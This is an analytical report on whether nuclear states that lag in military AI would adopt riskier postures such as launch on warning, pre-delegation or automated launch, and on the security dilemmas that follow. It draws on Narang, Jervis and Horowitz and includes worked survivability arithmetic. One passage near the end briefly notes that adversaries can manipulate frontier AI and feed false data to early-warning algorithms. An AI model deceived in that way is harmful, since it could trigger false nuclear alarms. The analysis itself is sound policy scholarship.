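# Nuclear escalation by states that lag in AI, and the security dilemmas that follow

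## Background: nuclear retaliation, postures and the security dilemma

Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All nine are modernising their nuclear forces and investing in military artificial intelligence (AI), as Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer noted in a June 2025 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), but some are moving faster than others. A slower state may believe that a rival's AI could soon find its missiles, defeat its army or give the rival a permanent lead. It might change little about its nuclear posture in response, or it might plan to fire sooner, give more people the authority to launch, or automate part of the decision. Any of those changes would worry its rivals.

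### Forces that survive a first strike

No state has a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack. The expectation of nuclear retaliation deters attackers, so a state's safety depends less on how many weapons it owns than on how many it could still fire after an enemy struck first. A second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Nuclear or conventional counterforce attacks threaten this capability by targeting an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that command them.

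States protect their retaliatory forces by hiding them, moving them, hardening them and building more of them. A missile submarine both hides and moves. A truck-mounted missile can move after a satellite detects it. A silo cannot move, but its concrete and steel will withstand anything except a very close hit. Analysts generally regard mobile launchers and submerged submarines as more survivable than silos. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, by the retired American lieutenant general Shanahan (2025), starts from this view.

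Having more launchers makes it more likely that some will survive an attack. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying any given launcher, and that each attempt is independent of the others. Against 20 launchers, the attacker should expect two to survive and has about a 12 per cent chance of destroying them all. Against 100 launchers, ten survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all falls to roughly one in 38,000. These figures depend on the assumption of independence. If a single method works against every launcher, such as a way of seeing through the camouflage they all use, then they fail together, and extra launchers add much less safety than the figures suggest.

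Surviving missiles are also useless if nobody can order them to fire. Nuclear command and control is the set of people, sensors, computers and communications through which leaders order nuclear weapons into use or hold them back. The political scientist Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, points out that an adversary who had penetrated or mapped this system might neutralise an entire arsenal without destroying a single warhead. (NC3 is the usual abbreviation for nuclear command, control and communications.)

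First-strike stability exists when neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis, because both sides' forces and command systems can survive an attack. It weakens when a state has to use its weapons early or lose them. The political scientist Robert Jervis observed that it matters where the weapons are vulnerable. A state is tempted to fire a missile early if an enemy can easily destroy it on the ground, but not to launch a bomber early if the bomber is easy to shoot down only after take-off.

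### Three regional postures

A nuclear posture is a state's nuclear forces, its plans for using them and its rules on who may order their use. States with similar warheads can have very different postures. Narang sorted the postures of the regional nuclear powers (all nuclear states except the United States and Russia) into three types, which MIT News summarises in *The varieties of nuclear strategy*.

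A state with a catalytic posture uses a small arsenal to draw a superpower, usually the United States, into a conflict on its behalf. South Africa, for example, planned to reveal or test one of its six bombs to compel American help. A state with an assured retaliation posture plans to answer a nuclear attack with the forces that survive it, and does not threaten early first use of nuclear weapons. Narang's examples are China and India. A state with an asymmetric escalation posture threatens early first use to deter a conventionally stronger opponent. France did this in the Cold War. Pakistan has done it since 1998, when, according to Narang's *Posturing for Peace?* (2010), it gave up a catalytic posture.

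Each posture has a weakness. A catalytic posture fails if the patron does not intervene. Assured retaliation may not deter a limited conventional war, because an enemy may bet that the war will stay conventional. Asymmetric escalation addresses this by threatening early nuclear use, but the threat is believable only if the weapons are ready early, often in the hands of military commanders, and this makes them harder to control. In *What Does it Take to Deter?* Narang found that asymmetric escalation was the only posture that deterred rivals from starting and escalating conventional conflicts, and that assured retaliation failed against intense ones. But in H-Diplo/ISSF's *ISSF Roundtable 7 17*, a scholarly exchange about his book, he worried that the apparent success of asymmetric escalation might encourage other states to adopt it despite the higher risk of inadvertent nuclear use.

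Real nuclear postures are less distinct than these categories suggest. Narang calls the categories "mutually exclusive and empirically exhaustive" (quoted in a review published by the Arms Control Association), but Krepon (2015), a co-founder of the Stimson Center think tank, replied that every nuclear posture sends mixed messages of all three kinds. Narang designed the scheme for regional powers, so applying it to Russia takes it beyond its intended scope, although "threatens early first use against a conventionally stronger opponent" can describe a large state as well as a small one.

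### Who may launch, and how soon

Leaders want nuclear weapons that always work when they order a launch and never work otherwise. The scholar Peter Feaver called this the always/never problem. It has no complete solution, because a safeguard against an unwanted launch can also prevent an intended one. For example, a coded lock on a warhead stops a rogue officer, but it also stops a loyal officer whose capital has just been destroyed. Narang describes the choice as one between a force that fails safe, meaning that crews cannot launch if they lose contact with the leadership, and a force that fails deadly, meaning that they still can.

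Launch on warning means launching a retaliatory strike when sensors report incoming missiles, before any has landed. This gets missiles out of their silos before the enemy's warheads arrive, but a leader has only minutes to decide and has to trust the sensors. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and catastrophe was avoided partly because the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, chose not to pass on the alarm. Russia and the United States both keep forces ready to launch within minutes, while France does not have a launch-on-warning policy. American officials often prefer the phrase "launch under attack", arguing that several independent sensors would have to confirm the attack. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds that phrase misleading,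 because the American missiles would still launch before anything had exploded.

Pre-delegation means giving lower commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. An enemy then cannot prevent retaliation by killing the leader or cutting communications. Pre-delegation also makes threats to use short-range weapons on a battlefield more believable, because the people holding them need not wait for orders that may never arrive. The danger is that officers under extreme stress, who may have had little practice with the weapons, will launch them when no senior leader wanted them to.

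A crew may be physically able to fire nuclear weapons without having the authority to do so. A British missile submarine, for example, carries all the information its crew needs to launch. In Narang's account, every nuclear state gives its forces this ability at some point, and states differ mainly in when. Some do it in peacetime, some early in a crisis, and others as late as they can, possibly only after a nuclear strike has hit them. A state that keeps its warheads and missiles apart in peacetime may therefore look very cautious but still loosen control quickly once war seems near.

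Automated launch goes further by letting a machine, once activated, order or transmit a nuclear strike without a fresh human decision. The machine could retaliate even if every leader were dead, so a rival who knows about it has less reason to attempt a strike on the leadership. But unlike a commander with pre-delegated authority, it cannot doubt the evidence as Petrov did and wait, so a false alarm that meets its launch conditions will cause a launch. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal launch decisions. That is somewhat reassuring, though automated launch does not strictly require AI and could run on much older machinery.

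### The security dilemma

All of these measures can be meant purely for defence and still alarm a rival. John Herz and Herbert Butterfield both described this general problem in the early 1950s. Herz, who coined the term "security dilemma", wrote of groups that seek power because they fear attack, and so frighten their neighbours into doing the same. Butterfield called the condition "Hobbesian fear". *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'* recounts that Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders and diplomats overcoming their mutual suspicion, and that Herz disagreed.

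A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the idea the form that most later writers use. In one of its examples, Britain needed a fleet that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid coasts, cut trade and isolate colonies, whatever Britain intended.

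Jervis then argued that the severity of the dilemma depends largely on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If defence is cheaper, arms races tend to die down. For example, if one side adds 100 units of force, the other feels safe again after adding 50, the first replies with 25, and so on, the build-up levels off at 200 extra units in total. If every reply has to be larger than the move that provoked it, the build-up continues without limit. The same variable determines whether striking first with existing forces is advantageous, which affects how leaders behave in a crisis more than it affects budgets.

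The other variable is whether an observer can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Nuclear weapons reverse the usual labels. A missile aimed at cities is defensive in Jervis's sense, because its owner can credibly threaten to use it only in response to an attack on itself or its closest allies. Defenses that protect a state's own cities are offensive, because a state that no longer fears retaliation is freer to attack.

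Combining the two variables gives Jervis's four worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but states may find compatible policies |
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; others get warning | Doubly stable |

In a nuclear version of the doubly dangerous world, both sides would rely on vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's missiles. Secure second-strike forces have the same effect as an advantage for defence, since both sides can have them at once and neither gains by attacking. Submarines also make it easier to tell offensive from defensive weapons. A land-based missile can destroy another land-based missile, so other states can't tell from its existence whether its owner plans to retaliate or to attack. But one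 side's missile submarines are not the main threat to the other's. Hunting those takes anti-submarine forces, and Jervis thought that a state with no wish to attack could show this by not building them. He acknowledged that a navy also wants anti-submarine forces to protect shipping, and that it needs to research anti-submarine warfare to know whether its own submarines are safe.

The worry is that AI could give attackers the advantage by making submarines and mobile launchers easier to track, and that the sensors and software involved look much the same whether their owner wants to protect convoys or disarm an enemy.

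Rosato (2026) gives technology less weight, arguing in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If he is right, AI changes what they compete over but has little effect on whether they compete. On Jervis's view, much depends on whether AI helps those who search more than those who hide, which is at least partly a technical question.

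### Where military AI touches nuclear forces

Some military AI could be built into nuclear forces, in command systems or in delivery vehicles such as Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate by itself once deployed. But much of the concern is about AI in non-nuclear systems. Such AI could affect a retaliatory strike at six points.

To destroy hidden launchers, an attacker must first find them. AI can search satellite images, radar returns and underwater sound far faster than human analysts, and can help guide weapons to what it finds. AI-enabled conventional drones and missiles can also hit nuclear bases and radars, or win the ground war that a weaker state was counting on its nuclear weapons to prevent. Missile defence can then intercept missiles fired from the surviving launchers, and an improvement in that defence matters much more against ten missiles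 than against 100. In the earlier example, ten of 100 launchers survived; if each fires one missile and the defence stops eight, only two get through.

AI-assisted cyber operations could attack the command network without attacking the missiles themselves. They are also easy to misread, because many military systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. SIPRI gives the example of a cyberattack on a space system that supports both, which the victim treats as an attack on its nuclear deterrent. This would be inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act has an effect on the opponent that the attacker neither intended nor foresaw.

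Early warning and decision support shape what leaders believe is happening. AI might give them more time to think by processing sensor data faster, and better detection might prevent a false alarm. But AI could also cause false alarms, or make recommendations whose reasoning nobody can check in the time available. People tend to accept a machine's output without much scrutiny, which researchers call automation bias, and they would probably still do so during a missile alert.

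### What it means to lag

All nine nuclear-armed states have some AI, so this report defines "lagging" relative to a rival. A lagging state is any nuclear-armed state that believes its AI is materially behind a rival's, even if it leads other rivals.

A state that lags in AI is also not necessarily vulnerable. SIPRI judges that large and varied arsenals are likely to stay relatively secure in the near term, even against AI-enabled forces, while smaller ones may become more exposed. A state with mediocre AI and hundreds of well-dispersed missiles may have less to fear than one with good AI and a few dozen missiles. States ahead in AI worry too. Su and colleagues describe a May 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that argued for road-mobile missiles because AI and advanced sensors might one day expose American submarines.

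Leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which, as Jervis stressed, can differ from their actual situation. They can easily misjudge a rival's AI, because satellites can count silos but cannot show how well software identifies a missile truck under trees. The rival also has reasons to exaggerate this ability, to deter, and to hide it, to keep it effective. Shanahan argues that the mere perception that a state is bringing AI into its nuclear command, or considering less human oversight, could be destabilising.

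A government that feels exposed in this way has several options, including quieter submarines, more decoys and arms control talks. But much of the writing on AI and nuclear weapons predicts a more dangerous response. That prediction rests on two claims that need separate testing. The first is that lagging states adopt riskier nuclear postures, such as earlier first use, launch on warning, pre-delegation or automated launch. The second is that rivals see these countermeasures as threats and respond in ways that leave both sides less safe, creating further security dilemmas.

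## Why a state behind in AI might plan to use nuclear weapons earlier

The prediction that lagging states will adopt riskier nuclear postures combines two separate arguments. They are based on different fears, and one could be right even if the other is wrong.

A state that lags in AI might plan to use nuclear weapons earlier because it fears losing either a conventional war or its nuclear weapons. When AI makes a rival's conventional forces stronger or faster, the lagging state no longer expects its own army to hold, so it threatens to use nuclear weapons first and early in a war. A rival's AI can also make the lagging state's launchers and submarines easier to find. The state then builds more of them, adopts launch on warning, pre-delegates launch authority or automates part of the launch decision.

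A state can have one of these problems without the other. A state with a weak army and well-hidden submarines has reason to worry about invasion but little reason to fear a disarming strike, and the opposite is true of a state with a huge army and a few exposed missiles. The two problems also need different remedies, since making submarines quieter, for example, does nothing to stop tanks. A remedy for one problem can even worsen the other. If a state moves short-range nuclear weapons towards the front so that it can use them early, it also brings them within reach of the drones and missiles it fears.

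### How states choose a posture

The research organisation Rethink Priorities, in *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war*, describes the conventional route on its own: autonomous weapons might shift the balance of conventional power and leave the countries that are now much weaker more tempted to use nuclear weapons. Narang's theory of how regional powers choose their postures, which he calls posture optimization theory, gives that intuition a structure. Shaw, in *Posture Matters, but Stability Matters More*, a review of Narang's 2014 book, sets out its four questions, which come in a fixed order:

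1. Does the state have a powerful patron it can rely on? If so, it adopts a catalytic posture.
2. If not, does it face a nearby enemy with superior conventional forces that could attack it? If so, it adopts asymmetric escalation.
3. If it has neither a patron nor such an enemy, do its civilian leaders keep tight control of the military? If so, it adopts assured retaliation.
4. If officers have a freer hand, can the state afford the more expensive posture? If so, it adopts asymmetric escalation, and otherwise assured retaliation.

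A later question matters only when the earlier ones leave the state a choice. Narang found that asymmetric escalation deters best, and he explained why not every state adopts it in *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17* (McAllister, Coe and colleagues, 2015), the exchange about his book. Asymmetric escalation is expensive and hard to manage, so it is sensible for a state to give up some deterrent power if it can meet its wider aims in another way, but a state under severe threat does not have that option.

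Narang tested the theory on six states, three of which changed posture in the early 1990s, for a total of nine cases. Alexandre Debs, one of the reviewers, counted eight that the theory explains. The exception is Israel after 1991, which chose assured retaliation when the theory predicted asymmetric escalation. Debs and another reviewer, Andrew Coe, both suggested that a simpler theory that leaves out domestic politics would do about as well. Under that theory, a state with a patron adopts a catalytic posture, a conventionally weak state without one threatens early nuclear use, and a conventionally strong state relies on retaliation.

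Narang replied that he had started with that version and found that it gave the right answers for the wrong reasons. He argued that India and China chose assured retaliation because their civilian leaders wanted tight control over the weapons, and that conventional strength only made this choice possible. Nine cases are too few to show whether a theory with four variables is better than one with two. But the part of Narang's theory that matters here is its explanation of when postures shift, and Krepon, who disliked Narang's categories, accepted that the theory explains this well.

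### Losing conventional parity to a rival's AI

Both versions of the theory predict that a state will rely on assured retaliation if it has tight civilian control, no patron and an army that matches its neighbour's. If the neighbour then acquires drones and targeting software good enough to break through the state's defences within days, the answer to the second question changes from no to yes. Civilian control no longer affects the prediction, and both versions predict a move to early first use. Narang saw a similar pressure, without AI, in South Asia. Pakistan believes that India's conventional superiority leaves it no choice but to plan for early first use, and he warned that Indian plans for a quick offensive, known as Cold Start, would make matters worse.

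Narang's prediction applies only when the stronger enemy could cross the terrain between the two states and endanger the weaker one's existence. Debs would class China as conventionally weaker than its main potential enemies, which would lead the theory to predict, wrongly, that China threatens early nuclear use. Narang classes China as strong, because its population and territory would let it absorb an invasion. So a state would probably turn to asymmetric escalation if a neighbour could use AI to overrun it, but not necessarily if a rival's AI only won battles at sea, or on the far side of an ocean.

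A lagging state with a dependable ally that is strong in AI might also rely on that ally instead of changing its launch plans. This extends Narang's argument, in a 2015 article on North Korea and Iran, that North Korea's choice of strategy depended on China's role as a patron.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) considers the enemy's speed, whereas Narang's theory deals with its strength. Militaries want AI partly so that they can act before an opponent has finished deciding. Horowitz, a political scientist who served in the US Defense Department from 2022 to 2024, suggests that leaders may come to fear losing a conventional war so quickly that they have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear use, even to avoid decapitation (an attack that kills or cuts off the leadership). That fear would make launch on warning and pre-delegation more attractive.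 Most writers associate these measures with vulnerable missiles, but fear of a rapid conventional defeat could lead a state to adopt them even if the enemy had not located any of its missiles.

Horowitz also gives the case against expecting earlier nuclear use. Plans for nuclear use often start from a conventional war that is going badly, so planners have already allowed for stress and short deadlines. Even a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence. He makes an exception where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, because a conventional war could then put the nuclear force at risk.

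Rivals might not believe a threat to use nuclear weapons early. An article on automated nuclear weapons in War on the Rocks notes that there is a stigma against using them, and that a rival may conclude that a government would not follow through because the political, economic and social consequences would be too severe. Debs's comments on Narang suggest a partial answer. He doubts the threat when it comes from a state that could win without nuclear weapons, but a weak state might lose quickly and so has a reason to prepare to use them before it is too late. By that standard, falling behind in conventional AI makes a threat of early use more believable.

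*Threading the Needle* (2025), an article on conventional coercion in nuclear crises, partly supports the reply. It argues that asymmetric escalation postures make any conventional operation more likely to escalate and hold the attacker to stricter limits, so successful coercion should be rare. But it also predicts that challengers will keep trying to fight limited wars within those limits. It finds that nuclear superiority gives a conventionally weak target a bargaining advantage only when that superiority is large. A state that is behind in AI and has the smaller arsenal could not count on that advantage.

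Asymmetric escalation can be dangerous even if it makes crises less likely. Debs recalls Thomas Schelling's point that strategies which deter a crisis can make catastrophe more likely if a crisis comes anyway. Shaw objects that the leaders in Narang's theory seem to ignore this danger when they choose a posture. He also doubts that a shortage of money would stop a state from adopting asymmetric escalation, because it might do so with poor safeguards against unauthorised use. By Narang's own account, France had to adopt the posture before it was fully capable of it. A state reacting to a sudden advance in a neighbour's AI would be under similar pressure to adopt it before it was ready.

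### What a higher loss rate does to an arsenal

Narang's four questions don't cover how easily an enemy could find a state's nuclear weapons, so the survivability route needs a separate argument. That argument relies heavily on arithmetic. The numbers below are illustrative and don't describe any real arsenal. Whether AI could make nuclear forces as vulnerable as these numbers assume is a technical question, and Horowitz thinks the answer is unclear.

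Suppose a state has 100 warheads, and an attack destroys each of them with probability 0.80, independently of the others. The expected number of surviving warheads is 100 × 0.20 = 20. If the state's leaders think they need at least ten to deter the rival, the probability that they would have enough is about 99.8 per cent.

Now the rival's AI raises the chance of destroying each warhead to 0.95. Expected survivors fall to five, and the chance that at least ten survive falls to about 3 per cent. The attacker's success rate has risen by less than a fifth, but the expected retaliatory force has shrunk by three quarters. When an attack would already destroy most of an arsenal, a small rise in the attacker's success rate can eliminate most of the warheads that would have survived.

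The state could build more warheads. Doubling the arsenal to 200 would leave ten expected survivors, and getting back to 20 would take 400 warheads. It could also adopt launch on warning. Suppose that half the time all 100 warheads launch before the attack lands, and the other half an expected five survive, as before. The expected number of warheads available for retaliation is then 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 5 = 52.5.

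| Illustrative case | Expected warheads left for retaliation | Chance of at least ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 warheads, each destroyed with probability 0.80 | 20 | 99.8% |
| 100 warheads, each destroyed with probability 0.95 | 5 | 3% |
| 200 warheads, each destroyed with probability 0.95 | 10 | 55% |
| 100 warheads at 0.95, with launch on warning that works half the time | 52.5 | 51% |

The average of 52.5 warheads makes launch on warning look better than it is. After an attack, the state would have either 100 warheads or roughly five, and its chance of having at least ten is slightly lower than if it had doubled the arsenal. The main advantages of launch on warning are speed and cost, since a state that already has early-warning sensors and missiles on alert can change its plans much sooner than it can build 100 warheads. It could also do both, which in this example raises the chance of having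 at least ten to about 77 per cent.

Launch on warning guards against an attack that may never come, but it exposes the state to false alarms every year. If the yearly chance of a false alarm that leads to a launch were 1 per cent, the chance of at least one in 20 years would be about 18 per cent. A leader who thought an accidental launch as bad as a surprise attack should accept launch on warning only if it lowered the yearly chance of a real attack by more than 1 percentage point. Leaders who overestimate how likely the rival is to attack will also overestimate the benefit of launch on warning.

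All these figures assume that each warhead's survival is independent of the others', but warheads on the same missile or submarine are lost together, and launchers can share a weakness. Suppose the rival's search method has a 90 per cent chance of working, in which case the rival finds and destroys every warhead, and a 10 per cent chance of working badly, in which case each warhead has an even chance of surviving. Each warhead still has a 0.95 probability of being destroyed, and the expected number of survivors is still five, but the chance that none survive rises from about 0.6 per cent to 90 per cent.

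Doubling the arsenal barely helps in that case, since 200 warheads with a common weakness would also be wiped out nine times in ten. A state that suspects such a weakness has more reason to add a different kind of weapon or to launch sooner. The same odds might still deter the attacker, who cannot be sure that the method works before trying it and faces a 10 per cent chance of retaliation with about 50 warheads. Each government could look at the same odds and think itself the one in danger.

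### Horowitz's hypothesis about second-strike confidence

Horowitz generalizes this reasoning into a hypothesis that the less confidence nuclear-armed states have in their second-strike capabilities, the more likely they are to integrate AI in dangerous ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed. AI offers speed and endurance but is somewhat less reliable. A government that expects to lose most of its force in the first hour of a war might accept that trade-off, while one that trusts its submarines to survive would gain little from it.

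The hypothesis is about confidence, so a state's mistaken belief that it is vulnerable would have the same effect as a correct one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) similarly argues that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

Horowitz names Russia, North Korea and Pakistan as states that might be drawn to riskier uses of automation. Russia sees its conventional forces as inferior to those of the United States, so it may rely on its nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict, which could explain its interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers. North Korea, "or even Pakistan", might see itself as a highly vulnerable nuclear power and find automation more tempting.

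Russia is an awkward example because it has one of the two largest arsenals in the world and should be fairly confident that much of it would survive. Horowitz attributes its behaviour to conventional weakness, which belongs to the other route. An essay on superintelligence and deterrence from the Modern War Institute at West Point is closer to the hypothesis, suggesting that Russia's Poseidon drone may partly reflect lingering fears about the credibility of its deterrent. The essay also raises the possibility that states worried about American missile defence, especially the large programme called Golden Dome, might see automation as a necessary part of their retaliatory forces. Missile defence could make these states lose confidence in their second strike even if nobody could find their launchers.

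For contrast, Horowitz points to the United States, where senior officials have sounded unenthusiastic about putting AI into the core of the nuclear system. In 2016 the general in charge of the American bomber force said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, particularly for nuclear missions. This fits the hypothesis, but the United States is also rich, democratic and conventionally strong, and any of these might explain its caution. A better test would be a state where these explanations imply different levels of caution, such as an autocracy with a secure arsenal. Horowitz calls the matter an empirical question and says the integration of AI into nuclear forces is at too early a stage to judge.

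### Three stages of trust

The danger of a given use of AI also depends on how well its users understand it. Horowitz describes three stages that trust in a new technology tends to go through.

In the automation bias period, people believe the technology works better than it does. In 2003, for example, misplaced confidence in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe led to deadly friendly fire. Horowitz also cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system, some with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events it failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

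A trust gap follows, when the technology has improved but people remember its failures or see it as unproven. Union generals in the American Civil War stayed with muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. In nuclear early warning, a trust gap could lead people to ignore a system that would have exposed a false alarm. Finally, with enough experience, people's expectations match the technology's performance, which Horowitz calls calibration.

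He thinks the risk is greatest during the automation bias period, and there are reasons to expect a lagging state to struggle then. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge and experience of AI tend to be overconfident in it. Their finding concerns individuals, but a military with few experienced users may well have the same problem. Early-warning software is also especially hard to get right, because developers have no large record of real nuclear attacks to train it on and have to use simulated ones. A state that feels vulnerable has a motive to deploy such software before it is ready, and if the state is also behind in AI, its software would be worse.

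### Why a weaker state might hand the decision to a machine

James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, has written most directly about automation and weaker states. In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, he treats automated escalation as pre-delegation to a machine. Rendall and colleagues, citing his book *AI and the Bomb*, write that automated nuclear decision-making might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Johnson also writes in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022) that autonomous platforms might reduce a state's fear of decapitation, particularly when its nuclear opponent is much stronger.

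The worked example shows why the weaker side would care more. A state that expects 100 warheads to survive can lose its capital and still have many crews able to retaliate, but one that expects only five has to worry that the order will never reach them. Automated launch removes that worry and might let the state wait longer in a crisis. Horowitz sees a similar benefit in uncrewed nuclear platforms for countries with few weapons, because a vehicle that stays at sea or in the air for months might provide a more reliable second strike than one that keeps returning to base.

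Horowitz also doubts that many states would go this far, because leaders want to avoid commitments that limit their choices and to control any escalation themselves. Militaries also want reliable weapons and test new systems strictly, and they find systems that contain AI especially hard to validate. A military that seriously feared decapitation might be more willing to fully automate its early warning, but he thinks this is unlikely in practice because militaries increasingly understand how algorithms fail. He calls Russia "admittedly a large caveat" on uncrewed nuclear weapons.

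Rendall and colleagues reply that not every nuclear power can be relied on to keep the decision in human hands, citing the Soviet "dead hand" system (Perimeter) as a precedent. Distrust of an untested system also depends on how reliable the present one seems. A general who thinks the present system will probably fail in an attack has less reason to reject an unproven one than a general who thinks it will probably survive.

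A more serious difficulty for the lagging state is that its rival is better at AI. Rendall and colleagues note extensive evidence that clever adversaries can manipulate frontier AI systems, and Horowitz warns that hackers might feed false data to early-warning algorithms. A state that automated its deterrent with AI would depend for its survival on protecting that AI from a rival it believes is more capable. This is a reason to use simpler machinery or keep people in the system, and a cautious government might find it more persuasive than general appeals to human control.

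Automation could also make a nuclear threat more believable. A computer does not weigh the consequences of retaliation unless programmed to, so the article in War on the Rocks argues that leaders who activate an automated system can make it almost impossible for themselves to back down. Researchers have tested this with a survey experiment in Britain. The argument works better for retaliation than for early first use, because nuclear explosions on a state's own territory are a fairly clear trigger. Whether its army is about to collapse is a matter of judgement, and a rival might doubt that any government would leave it to a machine. The rival must also believe that the leaders can't switch the system off, though leaders who want to keep control will want to be able to.

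Autocrats often fear their own officers. That should make them reluctant to pre-delegate launch authority, since an officer who can fire a nuclear weapon without permission is a threat to the regime as well as to the enemy. In Narang's account, the leaders of India and China similarly preferred tight control and chose a posture that allowed it.

AI might reduce a ruler's need to trust officers with launch authority. Horowitz suggests that autocrats could at first resist delegating power to AI and later embrace it, because it reduces their dependence on soldiers who might refuse an order or turn their weapons on the regime. Involving fewer people in a launch also centralises the ruler's authority. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Johnson likewise suggests that automation may attract authoritarian regimes that want centralised control, with China as his example. If a machine could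 hold launch authority safely, a ruler who had avoided early-use plans because they required trusting officers would lose one of the main reasons to do so.

But people still have to build, maintain and guard the system. Many autocrats protect themselves by keeping several armed organisations that can check one another, and Horowitz notes that centralised, AI-enabled forces conflict with this practice. A ruler who fears a coup might reasonably worry that someone else could learn to operate the system.

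## How countermeasures set off further security dilemmas

A lagging state that disperses its missiles or shortens its launch procedures may do so only because it feels exposed. Its rival sees these changes but has to guess the reason for them.

### From tank-spotting software to nuclear alert

A nuclear-armed state that leads in AI might buy software that searches drone and satellite images for tanks, because it wants to be able to win a conventional war quickly against a nuclear-armed neighbour that lags behind. The neighbour's planners would realise that software able to recognise a tank under trees could probably learn to recognise a missile truck. They would have no way to test this, so they might plan to move their launchers out of garrison early in any crisis and to let launcher commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital.

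In a crisis, the lagging state moves its mobile missile launchers out of their bases. The leading state's analysts see this and suspect that officers in the field can now fire the missiles. A state would take these steps whether it feared an attack or was about to launch one. The leading state puts its own forces on higher alert and assigns more drones to follow the launchers, partly to get warning of a strike. The lagging state notices the drones, which seem to justify its original fear.

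Neither government has made an obvious mistake. In general terms, SIPRI expects AI to worsen the effects of precision weapons, missile defence and cyber operations, pushing nuclear states to build larger and more varied forces and to widen the conditions under which they would use nuclear weapons. Rivals can then more easily misjudge the threshold for nuclear use. SIPRI also warns that AI could embolden a state to aim conventional weapons at an opponent's nuclear forces, which would mean the lagging state's fears were justified from the start. The reaction can also spread to other states, as in the chain that some analysts trace from the United States through China and India to Pakistan.

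Even if each step towards escalation is plausible, the full sequence can be unlikely. Once the leading state has its software, four more steps must follow: the lagging state takes a countermeasure, the rival interprets it as preparation for attack, the rival responds, and the lagging state responds again. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the full sequence would happen about 24 per cent of the time. In practice the steps are probably linked, because a government inclined to see threats will tend to see one at every stage.

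### Why AI makes intentions hard to read

AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and Rendall and colleagues add that existing assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. An army can also improve a drone's software overnight without visibly changing the drone. Two governments may therefore judge the balance of power differently, and each may enter a war believing it has a good chance of winning.

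A leading state would struggle to reassure its rival. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), describes a similar problem before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan knew that its army was much better than the Russians thought, and Russia might have compromised had it known this too. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. A rival would likewise doubt a state that says its software cannot find missile trucks. If the state opens the software to inspection, it may also show the rival how to hide tanks from it.

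Even a successful inspection might not show whether a system is meant to track tanks or nuclear launchers, because the same software can do both. Retraining an image classifier on pictures of launchers changes its military purpose but not the drones, cameras or computers, so in Jervis's terms the offensive and defensive versions look alike.

Zatsepina (2026) argues in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that rivals will fill such gaps by assuming the worst, for example that an AI system is meant for pre-emptive targeting or is already part of nuclear command. A system that a state adopts to improve its own command can then look like preparation for attack. Governments may also understand deterrence differently. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back" and implies early, active measures, whereas the English word centres on threatening a response. Analysts who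 assume the terms are equivalent may misread a Russian move, as may software built on that assumption.

Zatsepina's argument is conceptual. She describes how a government could misread a rival, but she doesn't show that any has done so or make claims about how much Russia uses AI in its nuclear decisions. She also reviews proposals for stabilising uses of AI, such as better threat detection, crisis simulations and arms control verification, and concludes that they depend on transparency and trust that rivals rarely have. That seems right for verification but too strict for threat detection, since a state can avoid a false alarm whether or not its rival trusts it.

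### How each countermeasure looks to a rival

Some countermeasures would alarm a rival more than others. The responses below are predictions based on the theory of the security dilemma.

| Countermeasure | What the lagging state intends | What its rival sees | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger arsenal | More warheads survive an attack | More warheads available for a first strike | More warheads, missile defence and surveillance |
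| Launch on warning | Missiles leave before the attack lands | Missiles that a faulty sensor could release within minutes | Higher alert, plans to disable the command system early |
| Dispersal with pre-delegation | Retaliation is possible even if leaders die | Missiles leaving base, with many officers able to fire them | Higher alert, closer tracking of launchers |
| Attacks on satellites and sensors | The rival loses track of launchers | Possibly the opening move of a nuclear attack | Retaliation against satellites, pressure to act before losing more |
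| AI in its own early warning | Faster and more reliable warning | Faster launch decisions, by software it cannot inspect | Similar AI in its own system, plans to deceive or disrupt the software |
| Decoys or hardening | More launchers survive an attack | Targets that are harder to find or destroy | Better sensors, perhaps more accurate weapons |

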